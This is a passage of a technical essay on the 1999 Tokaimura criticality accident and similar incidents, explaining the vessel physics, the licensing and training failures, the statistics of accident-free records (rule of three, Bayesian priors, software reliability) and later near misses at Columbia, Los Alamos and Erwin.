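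The next day they had to dissolve the purified powder and mix the first lot. The storage column was awkward to use because its drain, from which they had to fill the product bottles, was only about 10 cm above the floor. The precipitation tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer. CNIC's *JCO Criticality Accident*, which draws on the trial records, cites the surviving worker as saying that the column also needed a temporary pipe, which the tank did not, and that the pipe had to come off whenever officials visited. This fits poorly with the NRC's finding that the regulator had done no inspections there since 1992, although officials may have made visits that did not count as inspections.

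During the lunch break, the leader of the three apparently asked a colleague whether they could mix the lot in the precipitation tank. The colleague, who was qualified to supervise nuclear fuel handling but was not the leader's superior, later admitted agreeing. Investigators had not been able to confirm this with the leader. According to Clefs CEA, the leader asked a production engineer, who saw no need to consult the safety managers. That consultation was optional under the company's rules.

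The crew dissolved each batch in a bucket, transferred the solution to a 5-litre steel container, and poured it through a funnel into the tank. One man stood on steps and poured while another stood on the floor and held the funnel.

| Time | Batches in the tank | Uranium (kg) | Solution (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 29 September | 4 | 9.6 | 26 |
| Morning of 30 September | 6 | 14.4 | 39 |
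| About 10:35 | Almost 7 | 16.6 | 45 |

By the evening of 29 September, the tank held four times its uranium limit, and more than the smallest mass that could go critical under the conditions most favorable to a chain reaction. The uranium stayed there overnight, and no one measured neutrons.

At about 10:35 the next morning, near the end of the seventh batch, the crew saw a blue flash, and gamma-ray alarms went off in three buildings. The seven batches of 2.4 kg contained 16.8 kg of uranium. Investigators later found 183 g still in the pouring container, so about 16.6 kg had reached the tank, which is the figure usually given.

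The operating record listed two batches dissolved on 28 September and two on 29 September, but the crew had dissolved none on the first day and four on the second. Managers had not signed the building's operating records since the 1993 campaign. None of the three men was wearing a radiation badge.

### Why the tank went critical and the column did not

The solution had the same concentration in the column as in the tank, so the difference between them came from the neutrons that escaped. For a bare cylinder of radius R and height H, a standard approximation is

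k = k∞ / (1 + L²B²), where B² = (2.405/R)² + (π/H)²

Here k∞ is the multiplication factor the solution would have if it filled all space, and L is a length that depends on how far neutrons travel in the solution. L²B² is the number of neutrons that escape for each one absorbed, so k is higher when B² is smaller. The values of B² follow from the dimensions of the vessels.

| Solution | Depth (cm) | B² (per cm²) |
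|---|---|---|
| 45 litres in a column 175 mm across | 187 | 0.076 |
| 26 litres in the tank (four batches) | 16 | 0.049 |
| 39 litres in the tank (six batches) | 24 | 0.028 |
| 45 litres in the tank (seven batches) | 28 | 0.024 |

For each neutron absorbed, about three times as many escape from the column as from the tank with seven batches. Adding more solution hardly changes the column's leakage, because nearly all of its B² comes from the radius. In the tank, every batch deepened the pool and reduced the leakage. Pouring a batch into the tank therefore raised k much more than pouring one into the column, though the two acts looked similar.

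The formula leaves out the vessel walls and anything outside them, including the water running through a cooling jacket around the lower half of the tank. That water reflected escaping neutrons back into the solution. According to Clefs CEA, 16.6 kg would not have been enough to go critical without it. JCO's workers had no reason to think of a cooling system as part of the safety margin.

### Twenty hours

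The first burst probably took the solution past prompt critical, judging by the doses the men received and readings at a nearby research institute. Tests with similar solutions suggest that it produced 4 to 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions, only 2 or 3% of the total of 2.5 × 10¹⁸. The rest came from the long, steady reaction that followed. Its power fell by only about half in the first 17 hours, as the cooling water kept removing heat that would otherwise have helped to stop it.

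Kanamori (2001), one of the outside experts who went to the site, reports in *JCO criticality accident termination operation* that JCO had no neutron detectors and no equipment for ending a chain reaction. JCO told the Science and Technology Agency about the accident at 11:19, 44 minutes after it began. Neutron measurements at the site did not begin until about 16:30, and showed up to 4.5 millisieverts (0.45 rem) an hour near the boundary. Until then it was hard to be sure that the reaction was still going.

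That evening, computer modelling suggested that removing the water from the jacket might stop the reaction. The pump and valves were outside the building, but close enough to the tank for the dose to be a serious problem, so small teams took turns. From 02:35 on 1 October they made ten trips, the first only to take photographs. They opened a drain valve, but little water came out. They then broke the pipe, and the power dropped to about a quarter but levelled off again. Finally they pushed out the rest of the water by forcing argon gas through the pipe, and at about 06:15 the reaction stopped. It had lasted 19 hours and 40 minutes.

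A fire engine then pumped in 17 litres of boric acid solution to keep the tank subcritical. The acid came from a laboratory about 10 km away because JCO had none. Twenty-four employees received measurable doses during the work. Early readings reached 120 millisieverts, though a later estimate put the highest dose at about 48.

### Doses, evacuation and the court

The man holding the funnel at the tank received about 16 to 20 gray-equivalent and died after 82 days. The man pouring received about 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. The third man, at a desk a few metres away, received 1 to 4.5 and left hospital after almost three months.

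This was the first process accident to give measurable doses to people outside the site. The nearest house was less than 200 metres from the building. At 15:00 the mayor of Tokaimura asked 161 people living within 350 metres to leave, without waiting for advice from the national or prefectural government. Some workers at a nearby timber yard learned of the danger only then, more than four hours after the burst. At 22:30 the prefecture advised about 310,000 people within 10 km to stay indoors, which they did for about 18 hours. By later estimates, no evacuated resident received more than 25 millisieverts.

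JCO had not told the fire service what kind of accident it was, and the three firefighters who took the men to hospital received 6 to 13 millisieverts. At 350 metres from the building, radiation had fallen to about an eightieth of its level at the boundary, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999). The commission judged that the release had no significant effect on residents' health.

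The government revoked JCO's licence. In March 2003 a court in Mito fined the company one million yen and gave suspended prison sentences to six managers and supervisors, including the former head of the plant, whom it also fined. The court gave lighter sentences than the prosecutors had asked for because it accepted that the defendants were not solely responsible, but it did not say who else was. CNIC criticises the trial for failing to call officials from the regulator and from PNC as witnesses.

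### "No possibility" of a criticality accident

According to the NRC, the review that led to the 1984 licence found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence" through malfunctions or similar failures. The tank could hold fifteen batches of strong solution, so this finding needed much more support than it had.

The approval rested mainly on the application's description of the work. Workers would weigh each batch before dissolving it, handle one batch at a time, and measure the solution again before it entered the tank. If they did all this, a malfunction could not put enough uranium in the tank for criticality. The tank's volume gave further protection at the intended concentration. The reviewers examined the design of the equipment but not the detail of how people would operate it, an omission the Nuclear Safety Commission later identified as one of the causes of the accident. They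 had considered what might happen if equipment failed while people followed the procedure, but had hardly considered what might happen if people stopped following it.

The reviewers also had no rules written for this kind of plant. The detailed guidelines for uranium processing covered enrichments only up to 5%, so officials applied them to the small building by analogy. A more general guideline required measures against a criticality accident at any facility where operating mistakes could cause one. The reviewers decided that no such accident could happen in this building, which meant that the requirement did not apply.

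CNIC makes the more serious charge that the official in charge of the review was on loan from PNC, the future customer, and went back there soon after approving the application. It also says the review covered the higher enrichment of the powder but not how JCO would make a solution. CNIC is a committed critic, but its point about the solution agrees with the commission's finding that the application did not describe that work properly.

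Because of this judgment, for years JCO did not have to install a criticality alarm, and the government left the plant out of its national plan for nuclear disasters. The gamma-ray alarms, which JCO had installed for other purposes, sounded on 30 September, and the staff left the buildings as they had practised. A criticality alarm would not have saved the two men, who received most of their dose in the first moments. The plant lacked the means to recognize the reaction and end it, which prolonged everyone else's exposure.

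JCO last taught workers about criticality before the accident in September 1994, and people newly assigned to the building got no such training. In 1992 the company had abolished the post of criticality control officer, whose job was to check independently that people followed the limits, and had given the work to a manager with wider duties. Its rules did not require a qualified fuel specialist to help write the work manuals.

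The NRC thinks the accident would probably not have happened if the crew had known that certain actions could start a chain reaction. Nobody can test that, but it is more plausible than the crew knowing the danger and going ahead anyway. At the trial, defendants said that nobody there understood criticality, and some had believed that a solution was less dangerous than a powder, when it is actually more dangerous.

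### What the clean record had shown

By 1999 JCO had a good deal of safe operating experience, and each part of it was sound evidence about the equipment and material involved. The precipitation tank had worked safely with single batches of weak solution, which confirmed what the calculation behind the 2.4 kg limit had already shown. The storage column had worked safely with six or seven batches of strong solution because it was too narrow to go critical. The main production lines had safely handled far larger quantities of uranium, at enrichments up to 5%.

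None of this experience involved six or seven batches of concentrated, 18.8% enriched solution in a vessel 450 mm across. But to people in the plant, the new method could easily look like a small variation on old ones, because the crew were mixing the usual lot in a familiar tank. The successful campaigns with the column showed only that a 40-litre lot was safe to mix in a column, though they seemed to show that the lot itself was safe.

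Experience with the main lines may have misled the crew in another way. According to Clefs CEA, the mass limit for uranium enriched to 5% was 16 kg, and the crew had carried that experience over to the more highly enriched material. The 16.6 kg they put in the tank is close to that limit, but the size of PNC's lot also explains the amount, since 40 litres needed six or seven batches whatever limit the crew had in mind. The old limit more plausibly explains why the amount alarmed nobody. At 5% enrichment, 16 kg of uranium contains 0.8 kg of uranium-235, whereas the solution in the tank contained 3.1 kg.

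Each earlier departure from the licence had also gone well, and the 1995 analysis had found two of them safe. A worker who had seen buckets replace one licensed vessel and the column replace the bottles had some reason to think the licence was stricter than necessary. For those changes it was, as far as criticality was concerned. The mass limit on the tank was necessary, but the workers could not have learned that from how the earlier changes turned out, because breaking a necessary rule also causes no accident until someone breaks it by enough.

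In 1997 a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby led regulators to consider which sites needed inspecting. The NRC reports that they decided against inspecting JCO because it had had no reportable events. By then, workers had been dissolving uranium in buckets for about four years and mixing lots in the column for about two. An inspector could have read about both practices in the company's work manual that October.

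## Accident statistics: what a record without failures can and cannot support

When regulators decided in 1997 not to inspect JCO, they relied on a record with no reportable events. Surgeons and software engineers also have to interpret records without failures. Statisticians can use such a record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. The history of nuclear plants is a good test of that assumption.

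### How often plants had accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 22 plant accidents and found none in about the first decade of work with significant quantities of fissile material. Around 1960 the United States and Russia each had about one a year. From the mid-1960s the frequency fell to roughly one in ten years.

| Years | United States | Russia | Britain and Japan | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
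| 1945–1952 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–1957 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1958–1965 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 1966–1999 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.18 |

The rate of one accident in ten years fits Russia, which had three in the last 34 years of the table. The four countries together had six in that time, or about one every six years.

The description of a first decade without accidents fits the United States better than Russia. Besides Hanford, the Oak Ridge uranium plant was running by the summer of 1945, according to the manual Schlesser edited. The first American plant accident happened in June 1958, while the first Russian one happened in March 1953, about four years after Mayak began separating plutonium.

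In a 1973 lecture, Roy Reider said that there had been too few accidents for any statistical analysis, and that people mostly used accident statistics for comparisons that suited them. Twenty-two accidents are too few to estimate the risk at a particular plant, but they are enough to test whether a clean record would have predicted what happened next.

### The rule of three

Suppose that accidents happen at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of n years without an accident is then

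P(no accident in n years) = e^(−λn)

A long run without failures is unlikely if the failure rate is high. At a rate λ, a run of length n has no failures with probability e^(−λn). The highest rate that still gives this a 5% chance satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

After n years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the yearly accident rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 3%.

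Eypasch and colleagues give the formula 3/n for more than 30 patients. Each patient either has the complication or doesn't, so 3/n is slightly too high for small groups. For 13 patients it gives 23%, while the exact bound is 21%. Accident rates per year don't need this restriction, because a year can contain more than one accident and the exponential formula holds for any length of time.

The bound is the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, and the true rate may be far lower. Adding up several such bounds can give a badly wrong total, a point that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes about medical decisions. If a plant with five similar tanks has run for 13 years without an accident, each tank has a bound of 0.23 accidents a year, and the five bounds add up to 1.15. But the plant as a whole has also gone 13 years without an accident, so its bound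 is 0.23.

### Thirteen clean years in the United States

American plants operated for 13 years, from 1945 through 1957, without a criticality accident. At the end of 1957, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.23 accidents a year, or an average of at most 1.6 over the next seven years.

Between 1958 and 1964 there were six criticality accidents. If accidents occur at random with an average of m in a period, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k as e^(−m)·m^k/k!. Even with m = 1.6, the top of the plausible range, the probability of six or more accidents was only about 0.6%.

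The accident rate was not constant. McLaughlin and colleagues write that plants handled much less fissile material in the first decade than in later ones. Production and the scale of operations grew very quickly from the late 1950s, and they report a suggestion that attention to criticality safety did not grow to match.

Counting in years hid this growth. Suppose the risk per tonne of material handled was constant, and plants handled ten times as much a year after 1957 as before (an invented figure). The 13 early years would then be equivalent to 1.3 later ones, and the bound for the later years would be 2.3 accidents a year, or 16 in seven years. Six accidents would be unremarkable, and even a fourfold increase would have raised the seven-year bound above six.

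The official could not have learned from the accident record which unit to use. The count is zero whether the work is measured in years, tonnes, transfers or hours, but the forecasts differ widely once the work expands. Growth may also have changed the work, for instance by bringing in larger vessels, and then a forecast per tonne would have been too low as well.

The review lists 16 accidents in American reactors and critical experiments from 1945 to 1957, or 1.2 a year, and seven from 1958 to 1964, or 1.0 a year. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have been eight or nine accidents for the later period, close to the actual seven. The assumption of a constant rate worked tolerably well here, perhaps because the laboratories kept doing much the same kind of work.

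The comparison also shows how much the clean record depended on what the official chose to count. The 13 years were clean only for plants, and a count of every American criticality accident would have come to 16.

### How far to trust the 0.6%

The count starts in 1945. The plants were running by then but held little material at first, so the count could reasonably start later, when the quantities became significant. That would shorten the clean record and raise the upper bound on the accident rate.

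| Start of the count | Clean years to 1957 | Bound per year | Average allowed in 1958–1964 | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 13 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| 1948 | 10 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 1950 | 8 | 0.37 | 2.6 | 5% |

The boundaries of the periods were also chosen after the accidents had happened. The accident-free period ends in 1957 because the first accident happened in 1958, and the second period ends in 1964 because the sixth accident happened that year.

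The 3/n bound lies above the true accident rate 95% of the time even when every clean run ends just before the first accident. Decision Science News, a blog, simulated a related case with true defect rates of one, two and three per thousand. When the clean run stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all the bounds were above the true rate, so stopping early makes the rule more cautious than its 95% level implies.

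The choice does affect the forecast, though, because it guaranteed that the second period would contain the accident that ended the clean run. Only the other five were left to chance. With an average of 1.6, the probability of five or more accidents is 2.4%, four times the original figure.

A different calculation avoids dividing the record into periods. The United States had seven plant accidents in the 55 years from 1945 to 1999. If they had been scattered at random, the chance that some seven-year stretch would contain at least six of them is about one in a thousand. This probability comes from the scan statistic, a standard method for assessing clusters that allows for searching every possible stretch. So although the 0.6% is a rough figure, the conclusion that the rate changed does not depend on it.

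A clean record can also be wrong, and the rule of three accounts for chance but not for unreported accidents. An analyst who trusted the review's 1989 list, which showed no Soviet plant accidents in about 40 years of operation, would have calculated an upper bound of 0.075 accidents a year. The list was missing twelve accidents, so the true rate was about 0.3 a year, four times the bound.

### When the danger is a threshold

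Using a constant accident rate assumes that the risk is the same every year, regardless of earlier years. This assumption does not hold for a vessel in which uranium slowly collects, as at Mayak in 1957. The risk from each further buildup depends on where the critical threshold might be.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, it can be written as

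odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A) / (chance of the evidence if B)

Suppose a vessel has operated safely with up to 60 units of uranium. This record rules out thresholds below 60 units, but it doesn't help distinguish a threshold of 61 from one of 1,000. A safe record was certain under either, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay the same. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so, even after ten thousand more safe runs at 60 units.

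The risk of the next step therefore depends on how a person spread their belief over all the possible thresholds beforehand. That spread is called the prior. If S(x) is the prior probability that the threshold lies above x, and operation has been safe up to x, the chance of hitting the threshold in the next d units is

risk = 1 − S(x + d)/S(x)

The table gives this risk for the next five units with three different priors.

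| Safe so far | Uniform from 0 to 100 | Exponential with a mean of 100 | Heavy-tailed, S(x) proportional to 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.9% | Not defined |
| 30 | 7.1% | 4.9% | 14.3% |
| 60 | 12.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 90 | 50% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

With the same safe record, the risk rises, stays level or falls, depending on the prior.

The uniform prior assumes that the threshold is certainly below 100, with every value equally likely. Each safe unit rules out one value, so the remaining values become more likely. This prior suits someone filling a wide tank with strong solution who knows that it must go critical before it is full.

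The exponential prior assumes a 1% chance of reaching the threshold in each unit, however many units have gone before. A safe record therefore neither raises nor lowers the risk of the next step. The prior also gives a chance of about 0.7% that the threshold lies beyond 500 units.

The heavy-tailed prior suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the threshold. The chance of getting safely from x to 2x is always one half, whether x is 10 or 1,000. Each safe unit is some evidence that the scale is large, so the risk of a small next step falls, but the risk of doubling stays at one half. The prior needs a lowest possible threshold above zero, because 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero.

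A safe run up to 60 had a 40% chance under the uniform prior and a 55% chance under the exponential one, so the record favours the exponential prior only slightly. Knowledge from outside the record can be much more informative. Suppose the Mayak plant had known before its 1953 accident that the vessel's threshold lay between 800 and 850 g of plutonium. Safe operation at the 500 g limit would have added nothing to that knowledge. The risk from adding another 5 g would have been zero at 500 g and 12.5% at 810 g.

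### Failure-free tests of software

Two 1993 papers applied similar reasoning to aircraft computers. A common target for an airliner's flight computers is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical test programme could show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. Even a thousand computers running side by side would need about 340 years. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is then tiny, but only if the versions fail independently, and testing that would take about as much running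 time as testing the system itself.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayes' theorem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone should expect who starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving t more is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = n/(n + t)

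A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten and only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. These figures come from the same formula as for the heavy-tailed threshold, so a clean record supports confident forecasts only over periods much shorter than itself. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as careful development and experience with similar products, and judged that none of it could close the gap to a billion hours. Their formula also assumes that the program is used under the same conditions as in the test.

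For the American plants, the formula gives a 35% chance (7/20) of at least one accident in the seven years after 1957, so an accident was quite possible despite the clean record. The formula gives only about a 0.2% chance of six or more, because it assumes a constant, though unknown, accident rate.

A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, is only one way to express ignorance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never happened. With 13 clean years, the flat prior gives an average rate of 0.077 accidents a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. A third prior, which treats all orders of magnitude as equally likely, gives no usable estimate after zero accidents.

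They also warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations, as in the example of the five tanks. They recommend candid estimates instead, with everything known included in the prior. In 1957 this would have included the 16 accidents in American laboratories and the plans to expand production, which both pointed to a higher accident rate but were missing from the plants' own clean record.

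Later work has tried to draw stronger conclusions from a clean record. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo start from the probability that a system has no fault that could ever make it fail. If that probability is 50%, a system that has run for n hours without failing has at least an 83% chance of surviving another n hours, whatever its failure rate would be if it did have a fault. If the probability is 90%, the chance is at least 97%.

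The comparable claim in a nuclear plant is that a vessel cannot go critical with any contents it might receive. Favourable geometry can justify this claim, and a clean record then adds to an already strong case. But the claim has to be true of the vessel in its current condition, which can differ from the design, as it did at Novosibirsk, where the vessel walls had bulged.

### How long the 22 processes had run

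The eight accidents compared earlier are mixed evidence on whether a long period of safe operation comes before an accident. The review gives a usable length of time for 13 of the 22 plant accidents. For eight of those 13, it is how long the process or method had been running. For the other five, it is only how long a harmful change or buildup had been under way.

| Length of time | Since the process or method started | Since the change or buildup started |
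|---|---|---|
| Under two weeks | Tokaimura 1999 (1 day), Idaho 1961 (fifth day after a shutdown), Wood River Junction 1964 (8 days), Electrostal 1965 (12 days) | Tomsk, December 1963 (8 days), Tomsk 1961 (13 days) |
| Two weeks to a year | Mayak 1958 (2 months), Mayak 1953 (at most 10 months) | Idaho 1978 (about a month), Mayak 1957 (2 months) |
| Longer | Los Alamos 1958 (over 7 years), Novosibirsk 1997 (13 years) | Windscale 1970 (several months, perhaps 2 years) |

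For the remaining nine accidents the review says nothing that fits either column.

Ten of the 13 accidents came within a year of the work starting or changing, and six came within two weeks. If the risk were constant throughout a process that ran for five years, the first two weeks would account for less than 1% of the total risk. New and changed work therefore appears to have been much more dangerous than established work.

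An accident that comes soon after a change was not necessarily caused by it, because plants change something all the time. If a plant alters a procedure, a valve or a shift pattern every month, every accident there will come within a month of a change, whether or not the change mattered. Hindsight also affects which change investigators choose as the starting point, and the review does not include a count of the processes, new or old, that ran safely.

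The bound from an accident-free record depends heavily on when the count starts. A plant at Electrostal, near Moscow, that converted uranium gas to oxide handled 2% enriched uranium for about 13 months without a criticality accident, then cleaned its equipment and switched to 6.5%. Twelve days later, uranium oxide that had got past the filters went critical in a vessel of the vacuum system. On the day of the accident, the 13 months gave an upper bound of 2.8 accidents a year, and the 12 days gave 91. The 12-day bound is too high to be much use as a forecast, but the 13-month bound came from less enriched uranium.

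### When clean years do lower the risk

The best reply to these doubts is that many processes are stable. Suppose a plant keeps the same equipment, material and procedures, and the amount of uranium in a tank varies randomly from batch to batch without drifting. An accident then requires a batch with an unusually large amount of uranium, and every batch is a fair test of how often that happens. After 3,000 safe batches, the rule of three puts the risk at no more than one in a thousand per batch, with 95% confidence, without anyone needing to know where the threshold is.

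Suppose someone begins with a belief equivalent to having seen one accident in ten years, so that their estimated rate is 0.1 a year. By Bayes' theorem, their estimate after n years without an accident is 1/(10 + n), which is 0.043 after 13 years and 0.017 after 50. Under these conditions, a clean record is evidence that the accident rate is lower than they first estimated.

By the same reasoning, the accident rate has very probably fallen since Tokaimura, unless plants have had accidents that they did not report. From 1966 to 1999 the four countries had 0.18 accidents a year. That rate would have produced four or five more by early 2026, but the American Nuclear Society still counted 22 then. The chance of having none at that rate is about 1%. The United States has had no plant accident since 1978, which gives an upper bound of about one accident every 16 years. The NCSD Education Committee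 credits better standards and equipment, among other things, for the improvement.

This evidence is about the average over many plants and is weak evidence about any one of them. Before September 1999, Japan had never had a criticality accident in a plant. The years in which JCO moved from licensed vessels to buckets were accident-free, so they improved Japan's safety record as much as any other years.

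Anyone who relies on a clean record for one process also has to show that conditions were stable. The record can't establish that, so they have to measure the quantities that set the threshold, including those that nobody expects to change. After as many as 3,900 safe transfers at Novosibirsk, the rule of three would have put the risk of an accident in the next transfer below one in a thousand, but nobody had measured the uranium in the receiver vessels.

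## Inspections and near misses: warnings that were there to be found

Work below the critical threshold may give no sign that a safety margin is shrinking, or it may give signs that people miss. Cases where someone found the lost margin before a chain reaction started help show which happens. American regulators have documented several since 1999.

### Columbia, 2016: a scrubber with three times its limit

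Westinghouse makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium at a plant near Columbia, South Carolina. Air from many of its processes passes through a scrubber, a large box where sprayed water removes gases and dust. The box is always wet and too big to have favourable geometry, so safety depended on keeping nearly all uranium out. From June 2009 the limit for its inlet section was 29 kg of uranium, the smallest mass that could go critical under ideal conditions.

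During the annual clean-out at the end of May 2016, workers took 197 kg of green sludge and lumps out of the inlet. It contained about 87 kg of uranium, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016).

Staff could have worked this out within days. On 30 May the laboratory reported that the first seven samples were 41 to 62% uranium. They came from 43.2 kg of material, so the sides of the inlet alone had held 18 to 27 kg of uranium. The next day a criticality engineer considered only the material still in the middle and judged that it did not threaten the limit. By 2 June a process engineer had the weight and uranium percentage of everything removed, and staff restarted the scrubber that day.

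They believed that the deposits were mostly fluoride, with little uranium. Samples of the scrubber's water had misled them, because the deposits hardly dissolved. When the laboratory's figures contradicted this belief, they doubted the samples and looked for a better method of analysis. They did not recognize until 13 July that the limit had probably been exceeded, and they shut the scrubber down the next day.

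On 20 July they restarted it without checking the packing, a bed of small plastic pieces just behind the inlet. Eight days later they shut it down again to check the packing. They removed another 255 kg of material, and the uranium in the packing had also exceeded its limit of 20.8 kg.

Signs of the buildup went back ten years.

| Date | What staff found or wrote down |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 23 kg of uranium in the packing and more than 29 kg in the inlet |
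| May 2009 | Uranium-rich material in the inlet, but less than the limit at the time, 1,956 kg |
| December 2009 | A significant deposit in the duct leading to the scrubber |
| August 2014 | A green puddle 38 mm deep in the duct |
| March 2015 | 64 kg of material in the ductwork |
| April 2015 | A revised clean-out procedure that put the trapped powder at 45 to 48% uranium |
| April 2016 | A 20 kg slab that fell from the top of the inlet while two operators were washing it |

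The safety analysis of June 2009 cut the limit from 1,956 kg to 29 kg, but assumed that only minor amounts of uranium would reach the scrubber. It considered sudden but not gradual accumulation. It also required workers to remove any deposit thicker than a light dusting and report its weight to the criticality staff, but the procedures on the plant floor required a report only above 19 kg. Inspectors filled in forms every quarter, but nobody combined the results.

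The uranium accountants also learned of the clean-out material and its uranium content on 1 June 2016, and entered it as a miscellaneous receipt for the following year.

The record doesn't show how long the inlet had been over its limit. In the six weeks after the clean-out it collected another 5 kg of uranium. At that rate it would pass the 29 kg limit in about eight months, so even a perfect clean-out once a year would not have kept it within the limit. But 87 kg would take about two years to build up, so either uranium had been collecting faster before or the yearly washing had left much of it behind. Westinghouse told the regulator, in a notice quoted by NRC (2016), that the last extensive clean-out was in 2009.

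### How close the scrubber was to critical

Westinghouse wrote in the same notice that the actual configuration "remained safe at all times", according to a copy that the French anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire (2017) published. A later analysis for the company estimated that k was about 0.89, roughly 18 dollars below critical, and that another 310 kg of uranium would have been needed to reach 0.98, the most the licence allowed.

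The NRC inspectors did not accept that this analysis described the event properly. It treated the deposit as a single compound that is 57% uranium, while the samples averaged 41%, and it assumed an enrichment of 4.1%, when the plant's normal figure that year was about 4.4%. The company had apparently not tested its computer code against measurements with that compound. The inspectors' calculations showed that there was enough uranium for a chain reaction. It had stayed subcritical because most of it lay in a trough, and a compact mound of the same material could have gone critical.

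Both sides could be right, because a k of 0.89 describes one arrangement of the uranium, while a limit set at the smallest critical mass covers every arrangement. Above 29 kg, safety depended on the shape, and operators were changing it with pressure washers without knowing how much uranium was there or what the limit was. The inspectors think the washing had probably put the material in the trough "by luck and not by design". Two weeks after the slab fell, the operators reported that it had not dissolved as the process engineer expected, and he told them to carry on.

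After its own investigation, Westinghouse blamed long-standing weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. In August 2017 the regulator ordered the company to make the improvements it had promised, but did not fine it (*Westinghouse fuel facility receives order from US NRC*, Nuclear Engineering International).

### A photograph at Los Alamos and a spill at Erwin

In August 2011, a plutonium worker at Los Alamos eliminated the safety margin by setting newly cast rods side by side in a glovebox to photograph them. The rods came from two containers that were supposed to be kept in separate places, and the worker propped them up with a piece of angle iron meant to keep plutonium items apart. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011* (Broderick and Davis, 2011) describes the event for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the federal body that oversees safety at weapons sites.

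A colleague came in and saw too much plutonium in one place. The rods were then put back in their containers, against rules that required workers to step away and call the criticality staff. Reaching in is risky because hands reflect neutrons.

Broderick and Davis write in a later memorandum, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011* (2011), that the mass "significantly exceeded" the posted limit. Neither memorandum gives the mass, the limit or k. The Center for Public Integrity, in *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), reports that there were eight rods and claims that a few more would have caused a disaster. The memoranda contain nothing to confirm or refute that.

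The laboratory stopped work for briefings, rewrote its procedures and made every plutonium handler in the building requalify under a stricter test. Six years later, a casting crew there put a plutonium-weapon component in a location, which took that location over its limit. Workers noticed three days later, when they moved the component again, according to the Associated Press' *Oversight panel* (2017). The laboratory insisted that there had never been any risk of a criticality accident, according to Oswald's *LANL* (2017).

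Nuclear Fuel Services was processing highly enriched uranium in solution at Erwin, Tennessee. Workers had drained some unused filters to move the glovebox that enclosed them, and had not resealed the pipework tightly. The next transfer, on 6 March 2006, sent about 35 litres of solution into the glovebox, and it ran out through the drains onto the floor. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006; Dissemination of Information* (2007) gives the volume but not the concentration. It concludes that the whole transfer would have been more than enough to make criticality possible in the glovebox.

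The same was true of an elevator pit in the floor, where solution could collect in a deeper pool. Nobody had treated the pit as a place where uranium might gather, and the company filled it with concrete afterwards.

Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before the spill. Their supervisors assumed it was harmless natural uranium left over from testing the equipment and did not investigate fully.

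| Event | Amount against the limit | How long it went unnoticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erwin 2006 | 35 litres of solution in a glovebox with no controls against accumulation | Yellow liquid seen several times before; the pit, until after the spill | The spill itself |
| Los Alamos 2011 | "Significantly" over; no figures published | Probably minutes | A colleague who walked in |
| Columbia 2016 | 87 kg of uranium in the inlet; limit 29 kg | Possibly many months; earlier deposits since 2006 | A clean-out, and six weeks later the laboratory's figures |
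| Los Alamos 2017 | Over; no figures published | Three days | Workers moving the item again |

Staff at Columbia and Erwin had therefore seen the material without recognising it as a warning, even though those at Columbia had weighed and analysed it. At Los Alamos, an inspection the week before the photograph was taken would have found nothing wrong. The warning there came from the second worker, who knew the limit.

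### How the field stopped relying on its record

In the late 1950s laboratories began publishing collections of measured critical masses and written safety guides, and an American national standard followed in 1964. A plant could then check a tank against measured values instead of relying on its own record of safe operation. The 2.4 kg limit at Tokaimura came from a guide of this kind.

Plants also replaced vessels. By 1968 Russian plants had reportedly replaced over 95% of their vessels of unfavourable shape.

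Alarms also spread, but an alarm sounds only once k has passed 1. It protects people from a second burst or a continuing reaction. To detect a shrinking margin, someone has to look for uranium where it should not be, by opening vessels, weighing deposits or measuring radiation from outside. Columbia did all of these. The readings from its quarterly gamma-ray surveys never reached the level that required action, partly because they depended on who held the instrument and where, and partly because they could show that uranium was present but not how much.

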